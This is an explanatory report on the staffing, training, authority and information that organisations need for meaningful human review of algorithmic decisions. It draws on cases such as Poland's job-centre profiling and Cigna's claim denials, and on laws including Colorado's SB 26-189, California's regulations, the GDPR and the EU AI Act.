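# Organisation-level controls for human review of AI decisions: trained reviewers, override authority and access to information

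## What does an organisation need behind each human review of an AI decision?

Banks, employers, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or a benefit. Many of them also assign people to check the system's output, either because a law requires it or because they want some protection against its mistakes. This is usually called human review or human oversight. The developer is the organisation that supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. An override is a reviewer's decision to change or set aside the system's recommendation or decision. Laws often require "meaningful" review, which means, with slight differences in wording, review by someone with the training, authority and information to change the outcome. Reviewers have little say over these conditions, because the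 deployer decides how many cases they get, what training they get, what they may change and what they see on their screens.

### The Polish job centres

Poland's public employment service ran a review arrangement of this kind between 2014 and 2019, and researchers have studied it closely. That is unusual, as there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency. The Polish tool was a points formula with no machine learning, but the staff who checked its results had the same role as the reviewer of an AI system.

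Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe how the tool sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, using 24 questions. The software answered eight of these from data already on file, such as age, sex and education. A counsellor answered the rest during an interview, choosing from fixed lists of answers. A formula then assigned the profile, which determined what help the person could apply for. About a third of the unemployed were assigned the third profile, which excluded them from all the regular programmes, and most of them got no offer of support.

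Counsellors could change the profile, but early ministry figures show that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Later research found a higher share, still under 4%. Lack of awareness doesn't explain this well, since 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people, so a rate of 0.58% means one or two changed profiles per caseload.

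A low override rate does not prove bad review, since staff would have had little to change if the formula had sorted nearly everyone correctly. But AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the end of the system, reports that 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. According to the article, staff left the results alone mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

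The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a longer list of causes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): excessive workloads, insufficient training, unclear guidelines on when and how to override, and results that advisers found hard to judge. It adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Workload and fear have the firmest support, because the AlgorithmWatch article that the EDPS cites for the case covers both but doesn't mention training or managers who prohibited overrides.

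The fieldwork and the ministry's statistics give details of the workload. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors who accepted the profile could move on to the next person, but those who changed it had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it registered every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say this requirement was one reason counsellors were reluctant to change profiles, because writing the justification took time and the ministry could inspect it.

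They also found that counsellors used their judgement in ways the override statistics could not capture. The list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. For a homeless client, one counsellor would choose "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills", depending on what she thought the real problem was. Practice also varied between offices. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin research institute, describes many clerks who treated the computer's result as final and others who used the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis.

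In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system because the government, rather than parliament, had decided which data it could use, not because of human review. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

### The procedure and what stands behind it

The counsellors had a good review procedure, meaning the steps one reviewer follows on one case: hold the interview, read the profile, accept or change it, and type a reason. Their difficulties came from outside the individual case. No counsellor could hire a colleague, rewrite the guidelines or overrule a manager who had forbidden changes to profiles. Those are matters of organisation-level control, meaning standing arrangements, such as staffing, training or delegated authority, that many individual reviews depend on.

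Much of the research on human review has focused on the individual reviewer's automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, returned to the Polish case and identified policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as other factors that shape review.

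The remedy depends on which explanation is right, and the override statistics can't distinguish between them. A counsellor who trusts the computer too much may need different training, while one who thinks the profile is wrong but has no time to write the justification needs a smaller caseload, and teaching them about automation bias won't help.

Four organisation-level controls recur: enough reviewers for the caseload, training, override authority, and access to information. Each is weak without the others. Suppose, for example, that a lender makes 50,000 AI-assisted consumer credit decisions a month. It bought its model from an outside developer, so the lender is the deployer. The model recommends approving or refusing each application, and the lender has qualified and assigned a group of staff, the reviewer pool, to check those recommendations.

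A reviewer may have the authority to turn any refusal into an approval but lack the information to judge when she should. If her screen shows only a score and the word "refuse", without the applicant's bank statements or the reasons for the model's score, she has nothing to check the score against and will either agree with it or guess.

A reviewer who has the whole file also needs time to read it. At the Polish average of 5.2 minutes each, 50,000 reviews a month would take about 4,300 hours. If the lender pays for a quarter of those hours, each case gets 78 seconds, and most of the file goes unread.

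Robodebt, an Australian debt recovery scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override them, at least in theory, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees approved them without proper review.

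Reviewers can also lack training. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R that scores the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Both groups can see the score, and the judges' authority is not in doubt. Yet judges and officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the score and were unsure how to use it in their decisions, and some followed it uncritically.

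A reviewer who has knowledge but no authority to change a decision achieves just as little. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Because of this need for authority, definitions of review tend to include the power to intervene. Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), on public benefits in the United States, requires that whoever oversees a system have "actual power to intercede". *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as requiring both the competence and the authority to change an output. In practice, organisations also limit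 override authority by the amount of money, the type of case and the direction of the change. The lender might let its reviewers turn refusals into approvals but never approvals into refusals.

Even with all four controls in place, reviewers respond to what their employer seems to want. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system without that design. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness whether or not anyone had stated those interests. For the lender, a bonus tied to low default rates could therefore undo much of the effect of training.

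An objection to the whole approach is that an organisation may use reviewers to excuse a system it should never have deployed. The EDPS accepts much of this. Citing Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), it also recommends institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment. Better staffing would have given the Polish counsellors time to disagree with the formula, but would not have improved the formula itself.

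### When the review happens

The lender also has to choose when its reviewers review a decision. They can do so before it takes effect, when an applicant appeals, or afterwards as part of a sample.

The EDPS considers human review most consequential when it happens before the decision takes effect, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. This kind of review is also the most expensive, since every case selected for review waits for a person and the number of reviewers has to grow with the number of applications.

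Review on appeal takes less of reviewers' time, because they see only the cases people complain about. But people have to know that there is something to complain about. The Polish system offered no appeal against a profile, and some of the unemployed people whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed would have struggled to use one, because they had not realised that a counsellor was profiling them or did not know which profile they had. Reviewers who hear appeals also need a different sort of authority. The lender has already sent its refusal, so they need the power to reverse a decision the organisation has made in its own name.

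With after-the-fact sampling, reviewers check a subset of finished decisions. Organisations use it when volumes are too high for anything else. If the lender samples 1% of its decisions, reviewers see 500 a month and the other 49,500 get no human review. The EDPS points out that harm may already have occurred by the time a reviewer finds an error, and that the sample can entirely miss mistakes concentrated in a small group of people. It recommends sampling across different groups, sampling more where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and using the findings to improve the system and the training. Sampling is good at showing patterns. A team that reads 500 decisions has a chance of noticing that the model keeps misreading the income of self-employed applicants, which a reviewer who sees one odd refusal couldn't distinguish from a fluke.

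Many deployers will want to combine several kinds of review. The lender could review large refusals before they go out, hear appeals on the other refusals and sample the approvals. It would then need staffing, training, authority and information to suit all three kinds of work.

### Who owns the controls

In most large organisations, no single department holds all of this. A lender would typically divide it roughly as follows.

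| Control | Usual owner | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enough reviewers | The business line (here, lending operations), which holds the budget | Applications rise and the number of reviewers stays the same |
| Training | Human resources, often with the developer's materials | The course explains the screens and leaves out the model's known errors |
| Override authority | Risk and legal write the policy; managers in the business line apply it | A manager discourages what the policy allows |
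| Access to information | Procurement negotiates the contract with the developer | The contract gives the lender no right to see the model's reasons |
| Checks on the other four | Internal audit | Auditors confirm that a reviewer clicked "agree" and stop there |

A review can fail even when each department does its own job competently. For example, procurement might negotiate a good price on a contract that doesn't include access to the model's reasons. Human resources, which hasn't seen the contract, then trains reviewers to examine those reasons, and the risk department writes a policy that requires every override to explain where the model went wrong. Reviewers soon find that they can't give this explanation without the model's reasons, so they can follow the policy only by agreeing with the model.

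Poland had a similar split between two levels of government. The labour ministry controlled the algorithm, the software with its green warning, and the handbook. Local government ran the job centres, which employed the counsellors. The reform gave the counsellors new duties without easing the staff shortage, so the ministry had created extra work for offices it did not run.

Growth creates the same kind of gap even when nobody makes a mistake. If the lender's volume rises from 50,000 decisions a month to 60,000 and the number of reviewers stays the same, the time for each case falls by a sixth. The training course, the override policy and the contract with the developer will not have changed, so the lender may not notice the shorter reviews unless someone is responsible for tracking minutes per case.

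## What do laws and regulators require of the organisation?

Nobody at the lender has to monitor how many minutes reviewers spend on each case unless a manager or a law requires it. Older laws on automated decisions mostly gave people a right to have a human consider their case and left organisations to work out what that involved. Some newer laws describe the reviewer's authority, training and access to information, and Colorado's does so in unusual detail.

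### Colorado's statute

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law on 14 May 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. A person who gets an adverse outcome can appeal to the deployer for "meaningful human review".

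The definition of that review first requires an individual, designated by the deployer, who has authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. A reviewer who can only pass complaints to someone else doesn't qualify. Some limits on authority seem compatible with this. The lender that lets reviewers approve refused loans, but never refuse approved ones, still gives them the authority they need here, because people can only request review of adverse outcomes. A limit on amount is riskier, because a reviewer who may only approve loans of up to $10,000 has no authority over a refused application for $25,000.

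The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The statute does not define that phrase, but for a loan it most naturally means bank statements and pay records rather than a score that software calculates from them. The reviewer needs training to conduct the review, though the statute sets no syllabus, minimum hours or test.

The next requirement is that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". This is the hardest requirement to prove because it depends on what she does in each case, whereas a deployer can arrange authority, training and evidence in advance. As in the Polish job centres, a low override rate alone cannot show whether she meets it.

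The reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. The deployer does not need source code, model weights or other trade secrets to meet this requirement. Much of the required information has to come from the developer, which must give deployers a description of the tool's known limitations and, where applicable, instructions for human review. The statute's list of developer duties does not expressly include disclosing the factors behind an individual output, so a lender whose contract gives it no right to see those factors could owe its reviewers information that it has no clear right to obtain.

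Large parts of health care and insurance fall outside these requirements. Insurers already covered by Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the statute also does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital would therefore have to offer this review to a rejected job applicant but generally not to a patient.

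Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. If a violation can be fixed, the Attorney General must normally give the organisation 60 days to fix it before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This cure period ends in 2030. For the first year, the legislature gave the Attorney General's office (the Department of Law) $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. With so few staff, the office will probably have to rely heavily on complaints and on the records that deployers must keep for at least three years.

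### What the Attorney General's rules add

The statute required the Attorney General to write rules on these rights by the start of 2027. The Colorado Department of Law published the first version, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, on 11 August 2026. The law firm Seyfarth said this version makes human review "a staffed, documented process".

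Under the August draft, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did, "whenever feasible". Her training has to cover three subjects:

- accuracy and objectivity in decision-making;
- the tool, including the information it considers, its intended use and its limitations;
- the subject of the decision, well enough to recognise when more evidence would help and to understand it.

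For the lender, the last of these means some knowledge of credit. A course that only explained the screens would cover little of what the draft requires.

The draft also goes beyond formal authority by barring upper management from steering the reviewer's decisions and requiring the deployer to protect her from retaliation. This addresses the fear that held back the Polish counsellors. It is less clear how the rule would apply to unspoken pressure. A bonus tied to low default rates could push reviewers towards refusals without any manager interfering in a case, and the draft has no definition of steering that would settle whether this counts.

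Automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in the review, but the draft lets a reviewer have a malfunctioning tool corrected and the decision process run again. These provisions are consistent if the tool can be reviewed but can't be used to help with the review. The statute's definition of the technology excludes some tools that only summarise or organise information. The ban therefore probably stops a reviewer from consulting a second model's score, but may not stop her from using software to sort documents.

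The deployer has 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days from receipt to complete the review and reply. Where possible, it must suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. The reply must give reasons specific to the person's evidence, not just a general account of how the tool works. The deployer must then record who the reviewer was, her authority and relevant training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, her access to information about the tool, her decision and her written justification. At the lender, anyone checking the recorded times could identify reviews that took 78 seconds.

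The draft is less convincing in one sentence, which treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reviewer can reverse a decision without reading the file, just as she can confirm one.

The department issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter that quotes the adopted text. The adopted rules keep the draft's 10-day and 45-day limits and its ban on automated help. They were not yet final as of 3 December.

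### What "commercially reasonable" means

The Colorado right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. In American commercial law, it generally means what a sensible business would do in the same circumstances, taking cost into account.

The August draft lists seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, none of them decisive alone: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether the harm is reversible, the value of looking at primary evidence, the deployer's size and capacity, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. A deployer that wants to refuse a review must show with specific evidence that the review would not be commercially reasonable. If the person faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that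 review is reasonable. The deployer can rebut this by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

The draft gives two worked examples with very different results. In one, a property company uses a tool to predict which low-income tenants will pay their rent, and declines to renew one tenant's lease. The tenant's data lists violations of the rental agreement but omits the finding that the tenant was not at fault for some of them. Running the tool again would not supply the missing finding, so the reviewer has to look at the tenant's own evidence. The presumption applies because housing is a basic need.

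In the other example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer checks that the tool worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal. The draft says the reviewer does not need to substantively review the underlying evidence. This seems to conflict with the statute, whose definition of meaningful review includes considering primary evidence and has no exception for small loans. The department could answer that the credit score was the only relevant evidence, but the score may itself be based on an error. A consumer lender would naturally look to this example for guidance, even though it describes a very limited review.

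The factors about capacity and available reviewers also give deployers an incentive to understaff, because a lender that hires too few reviewers could cite the shortage as a reason to offer less review. The burden of proof makes that argument harder, but the draft has no rule for shortages that the deployer caused.

### When human review takes a tool outside the rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions give organisations a different reason to invest in reviewers, because a tool falls outside the rules if human involvement meets a set standard. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information,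 and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the business does not have to give notice, explain the tool or let people opt out under these regulations.

An employer in California can therefore keep a CV-ranking tool outside the regulations by having competent recruiters properly review each decision. Businesses already using covered tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations would matter less to the lender, because California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law covers. They also do not apply to public agencies.

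Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the two states have "vastly different thresholds". Colorado's statute can cover a tool even when a competent person makes the decision, if the tool's output was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome. The central question in the rulemaking was how much more than minor the factor must be, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards.

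Under the stricter standard, an output would be exempt only if its effect on the decision was trifling, trivial or incidental. A deployer could show this by, for example, proving that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Under the looser standard, an output would be exempt if other information played a significantly larger part in the decision. Relevant evidence would include the decision-maker's knowledge of the subject, authority to decide, and independent review of substantial other information. The first standard would have pushed organisations to change when reviewers see the output. The second depends more on reviewers' knowledge and authority and on what else they read, which brings it closer to California's test.

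The department chose the looser standard but kept a presumption against the deployer. The adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if it produced a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed that output before or during the decision. The deployer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the authority, expertise and "time reasonably necessary" to do so. A decision that went against the output also helps rebut the presumption.

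The rules include an example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

California's test has no such presumption. In Colorado, a lender that reviews every application before deciding would need records that show what its reviewers did. If reviewers had 78 seconds per file, the lender would struggle to show that this was enough time, however qualified they were.

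### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Business groups object to both the presumption and the detail on human review. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the October version confused correlation with causation. That version presumed that the tool's output had influenced a decision when the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision was consistent with it. A trained reviewer who reached the same answer as the tool on independent grounds would trigger the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy.

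This point has some merit, since a good tool and a good reviewer should agree most of the time. But reviewers who simply accept the tool's output will also agree with it, and an outsider cannot distinguish the two cases from the decisions alone. The deployer can if it keeps records, which is a fair reason to make it produce the evidence, although this means more paperwork for organisations whose reviewers were already doing their job.

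Crenshaw also called the interim rule on human review more prescriptive than the statute, which it described as requiring only a trained individual with authority to override. But the statute's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the output and have information about the tool.

The Chamber has a better case on the parts that the statute does not mention, which are independence from the original decision-maker, protection from retaliation and a ban on automated help. The Attorney General has power to "clarify and implement" the right to review, so the case for each addition depends on whether it does either. Protection from retaliation seems easy to defend, because a reviewer who expects to be punished for using their authority is unlikely to use it. The ban on automated help is harder to derive from a statute that only requires the reviewer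 not to default to the output.

CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argued in July that a right to human review of routine operational decisions would spread compliance resources over many low-stakes cases, leaving less attention for people with serious complaints. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the department to recognise that a tool which only sorts cases for human review does not materially influence the decision. NetChoice, another technology trade group, preferred safe harbours, under which organisations that already comply with certain other laws would count as compliant with this one.

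By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed comments in October that called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams made the same point at the hearing. On human review, the obvious candidates are the phrase "whenever feasible" in the independence rule and the list of factors for commercial reasonableness. Both let a deployer argue that it need not provide the full version of human review.

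Industry groups also objected to the timetable. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), whose members include consumer lenders, said firms could not responsibly build a review function in "a matter of weeks". It said they would need qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence, and systems for tracking and documentation, and it asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar demands from technology and banking groups on the day of the hearing.

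The interim draft kept the January date. In a cover letter, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations came into compliance. Crenshaw objected that this statement would not bind the department later. AFSA's point is persuasive on practical grounds, because a lender can write an override policy in a week but cannot recruit and train people that quickly. The August draft set out its detailed requirements less than five months before the law's start date.

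A lawsuit may give organisations extra time. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that Senate Bill 26-189 replaced, and enforcement was on hold in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Staney reported in December that the court order still applied and would last until two weeks after the judge ruled. Because the case began as a challenge to the old law, how far the order protects deployers under the new one may be open to argument. A pause in enforcement also does not change the statute's start date, so a lender that waits for the ruling could lack records for decisions it has already made.

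### Britain and the European Union

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

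The articles do not list what a reviewer needs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has issued draft guidance on the new provisions. In its older guidance on AI, the ICO expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to overrule an AI recommendation, and to weigh the recommendation against all available data and other relevant factors. This guidance is the ICO's interpretation of the law, and a court could interpret Article 22A differently.

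Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the organisation must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. European data protection authorities have said in guidelines that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

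In a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore cannot safely assume that Article 22 is irrelevant just because an employee formally signs each refusal.

The EU AI Act addresses the reviewer more directly and divides the duties between developer and deployer. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". High-risk uses include recruitment, consumer credit scoring, public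 benefits, and pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Colorado's statute therefore takes effect eleven months before the EU's main rule on trained and empowered reviewers.

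Article 4 of the Act took effect earlier, on 2 February 2025. As enacted, it requires developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who work with AI systems know enough about them. The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to move this duty to governments. Even in its original form, Article 4 requires general AI literacy, so an organisation could meet it without teaching anyone how to review an AI decision, such as a loan refusal.

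The table sets out whom each law expects the organisation to train, empower and inform.

| Law | Trained | Empowered | Informed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 and its rules | The designated reviewer; the August draft names three subjects | The reviewer, to approve, modify or override | The reviewer, about the tool's use, limits, inputs and principal factors | Statute: 1 January 2027; rules: adopted 19 November 2026 |
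| California privacy regulations | No separate training duty in the test, but the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output | The reviewer, to make or change the decision | The reviewer, through the output and other relevant information | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Not specified | Not specified; ICO guidance expects authority to disagree | The person affected, about the decision | 5 February 2026 |
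| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified; guidelines expect competence | Guidelines expect authority to change the decision | Guidelines expect the reviewer to consider all relevant data | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 as enacted | Staff who operate or use AI systems | Not covered | Not covered separately | 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | People assigned to oversight | The same people, with "necessary support" | The same people, about the system's capacities and limitations | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

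For a decision such as a loan, none of these laws sets a number of reviewers or a minimum time per case, so the lender has to work out for itself how many people it needs. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the AI Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The Act's "necessary support" could include enough colleagues to share the work, and Colorado's adopted rules make adequate time part of the evidence that a decision-maker exercised independent judgement.

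## How many reviewers are needed, and how is the pool organised?

The lender can estimate the size of its reviewer pool from the work it expects. It multiplies the number of reviews a month by the time each takes, then divides by the hours one reviewer can give to them:

reviewers = (reviews per month × hours per review) ÷ (productive hours per reviewer × target utilisation)

Productive hours are the working hours left in a reviewer's month after leave, sickness, training and meetings. Target utilisation is the share of those hours that the lender plans to fill with reviews. It has to be below 100% because cases arrive unevenly.

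Suppose the lender refers 8% of its 50,000 monthly decisions to a person, or 4,000 cases. A second reviewer independently repeats 10% of them, bringing the total to 4,400 reviews. At 25 minutes each, they take 1,833 hours. A reviewer with 110 productive hours a month and a utilisation target of 85% can spend 93.5 hours on reviews, so the lender needs 19.6 reviewers, rounded up to 20.

With only 12 reviewers, the pool can finish about 2,700 reviews a month, and the backlog grows by about 1,700 a month. If a manager insists on clearing them all, the average review shrinks to about 15 minutes. A manager under pressure has some reason to prefer shorter reviews, because they are easy to miss, while a backlog appears in the monthly figures.

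The number of reviewers depends just as much on the other inputs. Referring 12% of decisions would take 30 reviewers, while giving every referred case a second review instead would take 36. Sending all 50,000 decisions to a person, with 10% still getting a second review, would take about 245.

The 25-minute figure needs the most care. The logs of an overstretched pool record how much time reviewers had, which may be much less than they needed. The lender would do better to time experienced reviewers who have no quota to meet.

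### Why a nearly full pool falls behind

The case for an 85% target comes from queueing theory, though the target can look wasteful to whoever pays for it. The table applies Erlang's formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, to the lender's 4,400 reviews. The calculation assumes that cases arrive at random during working hours, review times vary around 25 minutes and all reviewers share one queue.

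| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 2.5 minutes |
| 19 | 88% | 5 minutes |
| 18 | 93% | 13 minutes |
| 17 | 98% | 68 minutes |
| 16 | 104% | The backlog grows without limit |

The wait depends mostly on spare capacity. The work would fully occupy 16.7 reviewers, so cutting the pool from 20 to 17 reduces spare capacity from 3.3 reviewers to 0.3. Real waits will be longer than calculated, because applications come in bursts and reviewers go on holiday at the same time.

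Slow recovery from a busy month is a larger problem than an hour's wait, which does little harm to a loan applicant. If volume rises by 10% for one month, 17 reviewers who work every productive hour will end that month with about 350 unfinished reviews. When volume returns to normal, they will have only 37 spare hours a month, so the backlog will take four months to clear. A pool of 20 could handle the same increase without a lasting backlog.

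### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of reviewers spending very little time per case is at the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on the company's PxDx system, which uses a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors, called medical directors, signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, including 121,000 by one director, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

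At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours. If each doctor had 93.5 hours a month for reviews, like the lender's reviewers, about 134 doctors would need two months to do the work. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and was "not efficient".

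Cigna's estimates for one procedure help explain this. In 2014 it calculated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. The new denials would therefore save money only if they received almost no human review.

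Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. State law allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The court wrote that, at 1.2 seconds a request, a doctor "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". A judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' account is true when ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the court made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

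In the same ruling, the court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and held that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that the system had not processed their claims. The other three could continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, a similar class action was under way in Connecticut, and the California trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027. The court has not yet decided whether a review this short was lawful.

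### Choosing which cases go to a person

A lender that cannot afford 245 reviewers has to decide which cases its reviewers will see. It can refer cases when the model has low confidence, when the outcome would be adverse, when an applicant appeals, or at random.

Referring low-confidence cases to reviewers uses their time well if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small language models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers was used as its confidence. This was a useful guide to whether the answer was right on two sets of maths problems, but it was almost useless on multiple-choice medical questions, where accuracy barely changed with confidence until all 20 answers agreed. Even then, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A credit model may do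 better or worse, so the lender would have to check how well its confidence scores track accuracy before relying on them.

Referring some cases at random lets the organisation check how often the model is wrong when it is confident. Nobody finds this out if reviewers see only the doubtful cases. Saketos and colleagues met the same problem in their simulations, where the system learned whether an answer was right only if it sent the question to an expert. One version of their method relied on a running average of past results. After a few lucky results, it could overestimate the model's accuracy on a type of question, stop referring that type, and so never receive the expert answers that would correct the estimate. Their preferred method assumes that the model is less accurate than its results suggest until enough expert answers have come in, so it refers more cases early on.

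The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* gives 10% as an example sampling rate for decision logs and recommends that the sample include different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. For the lender, 10% is 5,000 decisions a month. At 25 minutes each, reviewing them would take more time than the whole pool of 20 reviewers has, so the lender would need a quicker check for the sample or a lower sampling rate.

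Reviewing every adverse outcome puts the effort where a mistake hurts the applicant most, but it is expensive. If the model recommends 10,000 refusals a month, reviewing them all would take about 49 reviewers. Reviewing only appeals is far cheaper. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and at that rate the lender would get 500 appeals a month, enough work for two or three reviewers.

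The low number of appeals is weak evidence of how many refusals were right. ProPublica's article describes the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Van Terheyden suspected that very few patients would push as hard as he did.

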